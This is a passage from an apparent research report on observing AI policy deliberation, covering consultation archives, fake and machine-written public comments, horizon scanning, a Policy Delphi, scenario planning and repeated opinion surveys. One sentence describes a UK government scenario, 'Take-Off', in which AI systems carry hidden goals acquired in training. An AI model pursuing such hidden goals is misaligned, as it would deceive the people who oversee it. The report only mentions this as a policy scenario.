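The Australian breakdown covers the 447 published submissions. The Colombian column is not strictly comparable with the others because the ministry's form recorded people's sector and made it hard to tell who was writing for an organisation, so a professor giving a private opinion may well be counted under universities.

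The governments made different efforts to reach people. Australia also held a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables. In total, 549 people attended, but the government released no details of who they were. Australia's consultation overlapped with a royal commission's report on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used automation to claim back welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno think this overlap may have made people more eager to respond. The NTIA asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find.

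Governments also differed in how they responded to the comments. Australia published an interim response in January 2024 that linked concerns to measures, including a temporary expert group on AI guardrails. It also responded to particular submissions, including ones from the software company Salesforce and an anonymous individual. The NTIA's head said that the agency had "listened to concerns" but did not specify which ones, and its final report did not show how the comments had influenced it. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the researchers by email that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated the relevant ones, but outsiders cannot check this because the roadmap did not mark any changes.

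Aaronson and Moreno rated all three governments on a scale of public participation and concluded that each had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none had been responsive. This seems right for the United States and Colombia but rather harsh on Australia. An observatory would have to record at least some of the Australian replies as uptake, because a reader can trace them from a submission to a measure. They also object that fewer than 1% of each population took part. But 1% of Australians would be over 250,000 people, and that many submissions might not contain many more distinct arguments than 510 would.

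Even when an archive is complete, researchers' filters may exclude many individuals' comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 13,698 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, including 146 unpublished comments that they had to obtain through freedom-of-information requests. They then dropped 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, about 80% of them written by individuals. After further exclusions, 2,664 comments remained.

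In these comments, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters at the same length, while universities, civil society groups and governments cited more research and legal sources. This is evidence against the worry that industry overwhelms regulators with technical material through public comments. However, the analysis counts citations, and short personal accounts, such as one of being rejected for a job by an automated system, usually have none.

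### Linking a submission to a clause

Suppose that a draft rule gives companies 30 days to report a failure of their AI system, a patients' group asks for 10, and the final rule requires 10. To find out whether the group had any influence, an analyst would have to:

1. split the draft and the final rule into separate obligations
2. split the submission into separate claims
3. match each claim to the obligation it is about
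4. find any official reply to the claim
5. match each draft obligation to its final version and decide whether it changed in substance
6. look for other explanations of the change.

Two recent projects have automated much of this for US rulemaking, in which agencies must publish a proposed rule, accept comments and consider them. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale et al., 2026) assembled 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. Language models extracted the provisions, claims and replies. Software that was cheaper to run then suggested matches among these, and a language model judged the plausible ones.

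Spangher and colleagues tested the system on the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proceeding on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The commission had, unusually, cited individual comments by number, and the system recovered 88% of about 1,200 known links between comments and replies. Across all agencies, officials agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Agencies directly adopted the wording of 10.8% of the comments matched to modified provisions and 26% of those matched to new provisions. Human reviewers checked a sample of these cases and upheld 80%.

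Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, looked more closely at 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others, but the difference within the same rulemaking was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The software could match comments to only 684 of 12,243 draft obligations, and most of the revisions were to obligations with no matched comments. Agencies also change their drafts because of White House review, lawsuits and second thoughts among their own staff, and any of these may explain a change that follows a request. This makes the sixth step the hardest.

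The fifth step is also harder than it looks. Fan and Yao first used software that compared the wording of the draft and final versions to judge whether each revision was editorial or changed what a company had to do. Its agreement with human readers was 0.14, little better than chance, while the two human readers' agreement with each other was 0.82. Changing "30 days" to "10 days" barely alters a sentence, but it matters a lot to the company.

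Both projects track obligations more than reasons. Spangher and colleagues left agencies' explanations for their rules to future work, although they note that many comments attack those explanations, for instance by disputing a scientific finding. An observatory of deliberation would have to analyze the explanations itself. It would also have to interpret official citations of comments carefully. Fan and Yao mention a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which roughly two-thirds of citations to comments came with no responsive change to the rule's text. Some of those citations may introduce a reasoned refusal, which counts as uptake, while others may only acknowledge the comment.

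Many AI consultations produce no clauses that an analyst could link submissions to. The NTIA's consultation led to a report, and the 40 consultations that Tran and colleagues studied led to documents such as guidance, white papers and reports. In these cases, an analyst could at best link a submission to a passage. Governments could make this much easier by numbering submissions, keeping every draft online and citing those numbers in their replies, as the Federal Communications Commission did in 2017.

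### False and machine-written submissions

The same 2017 proceeding is also the best-known case of mass fakery, which was carried out without language models. It drew about 25 million comments, and New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced around 8.5 million comments against the net neutrality rules, many in the names of people who had not agreed. A college student submitted more than 7 million comments supporting the rules under invented names.

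Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a flaw that let people inflate comment totals on the US government's main comment website. Anyone who attached a file could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public total. When Marcum and Haddad tried it, one total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000. On 4 September 2026, the government removed the question about how many people a commenter represents. US law requires agencies to consider the arguments in comments but not the number of comments (Marcum and Paine 2026, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*), though reporters and politicians do look at the number.

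In June 2025, Southern California's regional air-quality board voted 7 to 5 to reject rules phasing out gas appliances, against its staff's recommendation, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times report reprinted by Government Technology. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) reports that staff contacted a small sample of the senders, and at least three said they had not written. Sierra Club, which supported the rules, calls the comments AI-generated in its statement *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). CiviClick's founder told Canary Media that the company had not used AI in this case, though it does offer clients AI tools for personalising messages. In the San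 Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had never sent the comments that regulators received in their names.

Who sent a comment and who wrote it are separate questions, though reports on these cases often confuse them. A fake sender can use a template written by a human, and a real person can use a chatbot to improve the English in her complaint. Fake senders are the more serious problem for an observatory because they corrupt the record of who holds a view. Detecting AI-written text would not solve this problem, but contacting a random sample of the listed senders would help. If 15 of 200 people in such a sample denied submitting a comment, the share of false senders would probably be between 4% and 11%. The reports about Southern California do not give the sample size, so the three denials there can't be converted into a rate.

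AI-written submissions seem to be increasing quickly. A senior caseworker for Britain's Labour Party told The Guardian that half of the emails her office receives are now made with AI in some way, as Kommersant (2026) reported. The researcher Chris Schmitz has collected 84 cases across 11 jurisdictions where public bodies may be facing what he calls agentic flooding. Sizov (2026), in *AI Agents Are Swamping Public Services with Their Requests*, reports that complaints to the English housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, and that petitions to the German parliament also rose sharply. Schmitz does not claim that AI caused the rise, though in most of his cases the numbers were flat until 2022 and then grew at an accelerating rate. Some of the new applicants have legitimate claims that would otherwise have failed.

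If people let a language model decide what to argue as well as do the writing, the range of arguments could narrow. Spangher and colleagues had several models comment on proposed rules and compared the results with comments people had sent. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched one made by a real commenter. GPT-5 mini opposed a proposal outright in 5.1% of its claims, compared with 30.4% for people, and drew on personal experience in 0.8%, compared with 5.8%. Most of the models agreed least with labour unions, and instructing them to write as particular kinds of commenter did not fix this. These models are now more than a year old, and a person who explains her own problem to a chatbot would presumably get something closer to her own view. Still, an archive filled with such comments would make the public look more moderate and more interested in procedure than it is.

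Software can help to estimate how much of an archive is machine-written, but it is a poor judge of single comments. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 comments are machine-written, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 450 machine-written comments and 95 human ones, so about one accusation in six is false. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes an alternative that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2024, which estimates the share for a whole collection without labelling any one text. It treats the collection as a mixture:

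word pattern of the collection = (1 − *a*) × human pattern + *a* × machine pattern

The analyst learns the two patterns from texts of known origin, then finds the value of *a* that best fits the collection. For peer reviews at AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release, the estimate was between 6.5% and 16.9%. The method depends on good examples of both kinds of text, which change as people pick up phrases from chatbots and companies release new models.

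An observatory could also reduce the effect of volume by grouping comments. Spangher and colleagues used software that finds near-identical wording, which works on form letters but can miss messages that AI has rewritten one by one. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by the issue they raise, disclose how they weight duplicates, and document how they addressed each objection. Grouping by issue should work better on reworded messages. An official would then see 20,000 emails against a gas-appliance rule as a handful of objections to answer, but would still need to ask some of the senders whether they had sent them.

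## Horizon-scanning units and technology assessment offices

Horizon scanning starts earlier than public consultation, which usually happens once a government has something to propose. *Models of Horizon Scanning*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, defines it as a systematic search for early signs of potentially important developments, including matters at the margins of current thinking. A technology assessment office usually starts with a technology that legislators have already heard of, and studies its likely effects for a parliament or the public. Both kinds of institution get experts to reason about a technology before its effects are settled, so their archives could be a good source for an observatory of deliberation if they show where the experts disagreed.

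### From weak signal to report

Suppose in 2018 the staff of a scanning unit found a paper on software that could copy a person's voice from a short recording. They would log it as a weak signal, along with hundreds of others from journals, patents, news reports and conversations with researchers. They would filter out signals that were already well known, implausible or irrelevant to the government's work. A panel would score the rest, often for how likely each development was and how much it would matter, and meet to discuss the scores. Finally, the unit would write up the top ten or twenty for ministers.

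Filtering and scoring can both remove issues that an observatory would want. A group of ecologists has scanned for new conservation issues every year since 2009. According to The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), they look for novelty, balanced against a realistic chance of significant impact. The most successful issues are often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, while vague questions that many people already know do worse. This makes sense for a scan, but an observatory would need to follow a vague and familiar question like "will relying on machines make people less capable?" for as long as people kept arguing about it.

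Averaging scores can hide disagreement. If ten panellists rate the impact of voice cloning from 1 to 5, the average is 3 whether they all choose 3 or five choose 1 and five choose 5, and the issue gets the same place in the ranking. The workshop may bring out why the panel split, but only the people there will know unless someone writes the reasons down.

Cuhls (2020), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, describes foresight as more comprehensive than horizon scanning, though both can start debates about alternative futures. A unit that only scans may therefore produce a list and leave the debate to others. Wintle and colleagues (2024), in a chapter on scanning in conservation and other fields, conclude that scanning helps policymakers most when they build it into policy design.

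Scanning can also be cheap. The conservation scan has a budget of £9,000 a year and often spends less. One of its two funders, a British research council, paid about £60,000 in total for ten journal articles and some related papers.

### The Joint Research Centre before and after ChatGPT

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, uses software for much of the reading. Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues (2022), in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies in 2021*, describe a scan they ran in the first quarter of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The software mined a database of peer-reviewed papers published between 1996 and 2020 for topics that had recently taken off. Staff then chose the relevant ones, with help from the European Medicines Agency on health and biotechnology. For each topic they retrieved the matching papers, patents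 and EU-funded projects and calculated a measure of novelty:

activeness = documents from 2019 to 2021 ÷ documents from 1996 to 2021

A topic with 50 documents, 45 of them from the last three years, would score 90%. The researchers sometimes overrode the measure. Atomic-scale manufacturing scored only 44%, but they kept it because of its possible impact.

The scan produced 93 signals. Several concerned AI, including health chatbots, AI ethics, "green AI" and the detection of fake news, but none on the printed list was about large language models. The software had also detected many signals related to neural networks, the technology behind those models. The researchers left them out of the report, along with those on the Covid-19 virus, perhaps because both subjects seemed too well known to count as weak signals. If the JRC missed the rise of language models, it may have done so when choosing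 which signals to keep rather than when searching for them. The report does not list the discarded signals, so readers cannot check this.

The entry on health chatbots came closest to describing what followed. It mentions research on data security, patients' acceptance, ethics and automated diagnosis, but not people confiding suicidal thoughts to a general-purpose chatbot, which became a subject of public dispute within a few years.

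*Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025) lists 221 signals for 2024 in 12 clusters, one of them for AI and machine learning. The count rose from 93 after the team started using patents as well as papers to detect signals and ran separate searches on selected subjects, so the increase is not evidence that technology was changing faster. The Joint Research Centre's *Weak signals in Science and Technologies 2020* listed 75 signals.

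The 2024 scan covers papers up to June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Peer review is slow, so research prompted by ChatGPT would barely have begun to appear. A scan that relies on peer-reviewed papers will probably lag in AI, where companies make many of the advances and have little reason to wait for a journal.

The JRC's method also measures how much attention a topic gets rather than what people argue about it. A rising number of papers on AI ethics puts the topic on the list whether or not the researchers agree with one another. JRC reports on border control and nuclear safety have used the signals. The JRC's *Walking the tightrope of risks and opportunities on the horizon* describes how staff combined signals from regular scans into snapshots of possible futures, from which they identified 40 risks. This shows that the Commission's own analysts find the signals useful, but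 not that any signal changed a decision.

### The British government's AI scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises ministers and runs a foresight team. Its scenarios for AI in 2030 drew on more than 70 experts, but they date from 2023, so they don't record expectations from before ChatGPT's release. Between April and September 2023, GO-Science also prepared a paper on the most capable AI systems, which drew on more than 50 experts.

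The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the second edition, explains how the team built the first. They began with five "critical uncertainties", factors that were very important and very uncertain: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. They gave each factor two plausible extremes for 2030, which produced 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a story for each.

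The new edition rates capability, adoption and four other factors on scales from 1 to 5. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and most harms stay contained. In "Take-Off", AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and have hidden goals that they acquired by accident in training. GO-Science gives no likelihoods and expects the future to mix elements of all five scenarios. This suits the scenarios' purpose of helping officials test whether a policy would still work in different circumstances, but it also means that nobody will be able to judge in 2030 whether the scenarios were right.

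Public argument appears in the scenarios mostly as something that affects adoption. In "Slow Burn", populist parties campaign against AI, and public opposition deters some organisations from using it. GO-Science acknowledges that trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption. But a minister reading this learns only that people may object to AI in hospitals or courts, and little about why they object or whether their reasons are good.

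According to GO-Science, departments across government have used the first edition and often ask for it. The office doesn't name a decision that changed as a result.

### Checking old scans against events

Professional horizon scanners rarely go back to evaluate their past work. *Looking back from the horizon*, by the consultancy Firetail, reviews two of the firm's own reports from more than ten years earlier and calls foresight "a trade with no feedback". The reports got some trends right and underestimated others, and one or two weak signals faded away. A task force of the APF, a professional association of futurists, found that the field had been slow to study its own work systematically. One difficulty is how long foresight takes to have a detectable effect.

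The best figures on the accuracy of horizon scanning come from medicine. Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre predicted which new health technologies would have a large impact, and researchers compared its predictions with expert opinion three to five years later. The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that went on to have a high impact and correctly passed over 73% of the others.

Despite these seemingly respectable rates, only 14% of the flagged technologies turned out to matter, because few technologies have a large impact. The published rates together imply that only about 6% did. Out of 1,000 technologies, about 58 would have a large impact, and the centre would flag 41 of them and miss 17. It would also flag about 254 of the other 942.

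The study also found that 98% of the technologies the centre had passed over did not go on to have a large impact, but a centre that never flagged anything would have scored about 94%. The 71% figure is also uncertain. Its margin of error runs from 36% to 92%, which suggests that the sample contained only a few high-impact technologies.

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the 15 issues from their first conservation scan, held in 2009. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had a low effect, and three had not emerged. On a generous reading, 11 of the 15 were hits. But the people who ran the scan also judged the results, and they reviewed only the issues they had chosen, so the review can't show what share of important issues they missed. Conservation organisations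 had become more aware of most of the issues and more involved in them since 2009, though they might have done so without the scan.

There seems to be no comparable study for AI, though material for one exists. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 scanning exercises from 2020 to 2025, and Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans*, which contributed to the OECD report, collected 64 that are openly available. The OECD also calls for robust standards and points to the difficulty of interpreting early signals. A useful standard would be for every scan to publish the signals it rejected, since nobody can otherwise calculate how much it missed.

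A false alarm does little harm if it only leads to some extra reading, but a great deal if it leads to a new law. An observatory might even want to keep a record of false alarms. If experts warned in 2021 of a harm that never came, people should be able to find out whether the experts were wrong or whether precautions prevented it.

### A Policy Delphi on European AI governance

The Delphi method collects expert judgement through rounds of questionnaires. In the classic version, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, so that the panel moves towards a consensus or a forecast. The Policy Delphi is a variant designed to bring out disagreement, and it suits questions without a single correct answer.

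Ojanen and colleagues ran their survey in two rounds between April and June 2024. They tested their questions at a roundtable in Brussels and then invited 203 people. Most of the 29 who took part were academics, think-tank staff or EU policymakers, and only three worked in industry. Nineteen people answered the second questionnaire, including 12 who had answered the first.

The researchers improved their questions for the second round. They moved from risks and expectations to particular policies and dropped ranking questions, which respondents had found hard to answer. In the first round, citizen participation had ranked last of five priorities, but its average rank was 3.14 against 2.81 for the top priority, a very small difference among 21 or 22 people. Several respondents had stressed the importance of participation in their comments.

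In the second round, the experts were not asked to reconsider their earlier answers. The study therefore cannot show whether anyone changed their mind after reading someone else's reasons, which is what an observatory would most like to learn from repeated rounds.

In the first round, respondents rated statements about the future from 1 to 5, once for how likely they were and once for how desirable.

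| Statement | Average likelihood | Average desirability | Can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 | by 2034 |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models | 2.68 | 3.33 | "in the next few years" |
| Robust global governance of AI will exist | 2.91 | 4.38 | by the end of the decade |
| The EU will set up new forms of participation, such as citizen panels | 2.82 | 4.14 | no date given |
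| The European AI Office will become a powerful enforcer | 3.23 | 3.91 | by 2029 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach will prove future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 | no date given |

Ojanen and colleagues call the pattern in the third and fourth rows a "desirability-probability gap". Experts wanted global governance and citizen participation but did not expect them. One respondent thought it was more important to first define governance mechanisms that participation could feed into.

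The reported levels of consensus need some care, because the researchers counted a consensus as high when more than 80% of answers fell into two neighbouring categories. On restrictions for larger models, 41% chose "unlikely" and 41% chose "neutral", so the statement counts as a high consensus at 82% even though half of that group leaned neither way.

The experts remained divided on several policies. In the second round, 58% agreed that the EU should regulate the chips and computing power needed for AI, while 21% disagreed. They disagreed most about how important a new international scientific body would be. The average was 3.42, but the middle half of the answers was spread across three points of the five-point scale. The question's examples may partly explain this spread. One was an "Intergovernmental Panel for Climate Change for AI", which would assess evidence, and the other was a "CERN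 for AI", which would build things. An expert could easily want one and not the other.

Experts who gave similar numerical ratings for the risks of AI also differed in their written comments. Some were worried about social harm in the near future and others about threats to human survival. A database with only the ratings would have shown them as agreeing. One respondent found the language of safety "partly reductive" but thought it could make international cooperation possible.

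It is too early to say how well the panel did, because most of the dated statements are about dates still years away and some statements have no date. Ojanen and colleagues judged in 2025 that events had borne out several findings, including the lack of concrete restrictions on large models for safety reasons. This was a brief check of their own work, and governments have since intervened more directly in the release of new models. Respondents ranked enforcement resources as the most important condition for keeping the AI Act up to date. The researchers saw the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's 2025 proposal to simplify EU digital laws, as a test of this, and feared it could take some enforcement tools away from the authorities.

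The survey panel gave broad cooperation through the United Nations the lowest score, 2.79, of the five forums for global cooperation on the questionnaire. Fourteen months after the survey closed, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI, which complicates that answer.

### Technology assessment for parliaments

Some parliaments have their own offices to advise them on technology. The US Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995, and the Government Accountability Office now does part of that work. The UK Parliament has the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), the European Parliament has the STOA panel, and the German Bundestag has the TAB office. The Rathenau Institute does similar work in the Netherlands. The Danish Board of Technology became known for its consensus conferences, a form of mini-public in which citizens question experts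 and then write a joint statement.

SwissCore's *Governance of Emerging Technologies* summarises a guide that distinguishes expert assessment from participatory assessment and lists both alongside horizon scanning, foresight and text mining. Whether an assessment is expert or participatory affects who defines the problem.

A parliamentary committee might ask its technology assessment office whether hospitals should let software decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The staff would turn the request into questions they can research, review the evidence, interview doctors and developers, and send a draft to outside reviewers. They would then present the options to the committee, which may question a minister, propose an amendment or do nothing. If the committee asked only whether the software was accurate, the study would mostly be about error rates. It may leave out patients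 who object to being ranked by a machine at all, though in a consensus conference they could at least put that objection to the experts.

An observatory that kept both the committee's original request and the final report of a technology assessment could see which questions the staff added, narrowed or dropped. It would also need the minutes of the later hearing to see whether legislators used the report. Influence would still be about as hard to show as it is for consultation comments, because legislators may borrow an argument without citing the study, or cite the study in support of something they had already decided.

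Technology assessment offices can close, as the American one did after 23 years. An observatory that relied on a single office for its record of expert argument would have a gap in that record if the office closed.

### Disagreement from one edition to the next

GO-Science comes closest to publishing a comparable record. The 2026 edition has an annex that matches each new scenario with its nearest predecessor and explains the main changes.

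| 2026 scenario | Nearest earlier scenario | Changes in score, as listed in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | access from 1 to 2, adoption from 2 to 1 |
| Open Frontier | AI Wild West | capability from 3 to 1 |
| Augmented Growth | none; it replaces Unpredictable Advanced AI | new scenario |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | adoption from 3 to 5 |
| Take-Off | AI on a Knife Edge | safety from 4 to 1, global cooperation from 2 to 1 |

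The annex is more than most scanning units seem to offer, but some of the score changes are hard to interpret. GO-Science scores scenarios relative to the current state of AI, so a 1 for capability in 2026 describes much stronger systems than a 1 would have in 2023. The drop in capability from 3 to 1 for "Open Frontier" is meant to show that progress slows in this scenario instead of continuing. Its safety score drops further, from 4 to 1, and GO-Science explains that the new score reflects the scenario's themes more accurately and absorbs those of another scenario. A reader can't tell from this whether the experts changed their minds or the team corrected a score that had never fitted the scenario. The annex also gives "Slow Burn" a 2 for access, while the scenario itself gives it a 3.

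GO-Science made labour displacement a separate uncertainty after feedback from peer reviewers, who evidently thought the first edition had confused how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. The annex does not record who made this substantive argument or whether anyone objected, and the account of the method does not list the eight shortlisted scenarios that lost the vote.

The JRC's record is easier to reuse. Eulaerts and colleagues published the search query for each of their 2021 signals, so anyone with access to a database of papers could rerun the queries and see which topics had grown. That would test how well the scan predicted what scientists would work on next, but it would reveal little about disagreement because the software did not search for it.

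Two international assessments could do better. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published its 2026 edition in February. GO-Science cites it as evidence of what AI systems can do, so its judgements have already reached officials who write scenarios. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to give international deliberations the best available evidence. The panel first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and launched a preliminary report on 1 July.

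Standing assessments of this kind can either look for wording that everyone accepts or publish the disagreement. Agreed wording gives diplomats a firm basis for negotiation but hides the argument that produced it. Publishing the disagreement risks letting governments pick whichever expert suits them, but it is clearly better for an observatory. The UN panel is new enough to adopt habits that would make its later reports comparable with its first. It could number its main findings, keep the numbers from one report to the next, and state how many members dissented from each finding and why. If a later report dropped a finding, readers could at least see the earlier dissent.

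## Repeated surveys of the public and of experts

A repeated survey puts the same questions to comparable people at intervals, in rounds called waves. By contrast, the experts in the 2024 Policy Delphi on European AI governance got new questions in the second round, so the results don't show whether they changed their minds. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. According to Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. An observatory could use a series like this to find out whether an argument common in newspapers and consultation responses has reached people who don't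 respond to consultations.

### What has to stay the same

The difference between two survey waves measures a change in opinion only if the pollster used the same questions and methods in both. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. But in 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and only asked those who had heard at least a little about chatbots, so some of the 16-point rise may come from the new question. Much of the rise is probably real, because NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which tracks answers to a single question, found that the share of Americans who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November.

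A poll's answer options matter as much as its question. In February 2026, 63% of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in which the figures were 64% and 8%. Pew offered "not sure", which 16% chose, while the AP-NORC answers add up to nearly 100% without it. The apparent fourfold rise in the share who think AI is advancing too slowly may therefore reflect the different answer options rather than a change in opinion over those seven months.

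The order of the answer options can change responses too, so Pew swaps the first two for some respondents and always puts "equally concerned and excited" last. Earlier questions can also influence answers to later ones. For example, someone who has just answered several questions about layoffs may be gloomier about AI in general.

The pollster also has to recruit respondents in the same way each time. AP-NORC interviews members of a panel that NORC recruited by random selection, while many online polls rely on volunteers, who may use AI more than other people do. International averages are harder to compare over time when the list of countries changes. Stanford HAI notes that this has happened with the Ipsos AI Monitor, the best-known global series.

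The last thing to hold constant is the survey mode, meaning whether people answer online, by phone or in person. Pew Research Center (2026) states that its panel answered entirely online from October 2016 to June 2024, and that some members now answer by phone. The "more concerned" share went from 52% to 51% across the switch, which suggests the mode had little effect, although a real change in opinion and a mode effect could have cancelled out.

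### The error on a change

Each wave has its own sampling error, so the error on a difference between two waves is larger than the error on either. For two separate samples it is

margin of the difference = 1.96 × √( *d* × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ] )

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people giving a particular answer in each wave, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sample sizes. The factor 1.96 gives 95% confidence. The design effect, *d*, accounts for the precision lost when pollsters give extra weight to underrepresented groups, which has the same effect as using a smaller sample.

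The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. At 50%, and ignoring weighting, the sum inside the brackets is 0.000188 + 0.000189, and the margin comes to 3.8 points. A design effect of 1.5 raises it to 4.7. The center's own figure for the summer wave, 1.67, gives 4.9. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports these changes:

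| Answer | Feb–Mar | Jun–Jul | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 | +6.9 to +16.6 |
| Supports them | 21.3% | 14.4% | −6.9 | −10.8 to −3.1 |
| Thinks the government regulates AI too little | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 | −2.1 to +7.2 |
| Thinks the government regulates AI too much | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 | −2.8 to +2.9 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 | −7.2 to +2.4 |

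Of these, only the answers on data centres changed by more than chance would explain. Over four months, opposition to having one near their homes rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so one party following its leaders does not explain the shift. People's views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed.

The share who had used AI almost every day in the past month also fell, from 22% to 16%. The center did not include this in its list of tested changes, but the formula gives a margin of about 3.8 points, so the drop looks real. The result is odd next to NORC's figures. Students and teachers are on holiday in June and July, which may explain some of the drop. Anyone who checks twenty items should also expect about one to exceed the margin by chance.

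The formula doesn't account for the 1,241 people who answered both Annenberg surveys. When the same people answer twice, some of the sampling error cancels out, and the margin of error for the change is multiplied by roughly √(1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. For data centres *r* was 0.55, which should have cut the margin to about two-thirds, but it fell only to just under three-quarters, from 4.9 points to 3.6. The drawback is that people who answered questions about AI in February may pay more attention to it afterwards and so become less typical.

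### When the total stays flat

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth edition of the AI Monitor, covers 32 countries and concludes that attitudes have changed little since a jump between 2022 and 2023, when people were first getting used to ChatGPT. In the yearly figures that Stanford HAI reproduces, the share of people whom AI products make nervous likewise rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then was 50% and 52% in the next two years. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether continuous polling is worth paying for when opinion changes so little.

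Some repeated surveys show changes in opinion. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier, and that trust among people under 30 had dropped from 30% to 20%. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

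Other surveys differ on the direction. University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC*, which keeps its core wording from wave to wave, found that positive views of AI's effect on society had grown to a majority in December 2025. A few months earlier, Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) polled over 10,000 Americans and found 18% positive and 49% negative about AI's impact on the world. The gap is too large to be sampling error, so it probably comes from differences in the questions, the answer options or the people who agreed to take part. AP-NORC's 64% doesn't help settle the matter because it comes from a single wave.

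The South Carolina researchers also made an index of attitudes and split it at the median into "AI-exposed" and "AI-skeptical" Americans, with 44.9% in one group and 46.9% in the other. They describe the public as polarised, but a median split produces two groups of similar size whatever people think. To measure polarisation, an observatory would have to fix the cut-off in the first wave.

The best answer to the sceptic is that a total can stay flat while the groups inside it move in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks down the "more concerned than excited" answers by age:

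| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| All adults | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

In 2023 people in their fifties and early sixties were far more worried than people in their twenties. By 2026 the order had reversed, although the bottom row shows almost no change. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar reversal between the parties. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026, but it fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so these answers may reflect trust in the president more than views about AI.

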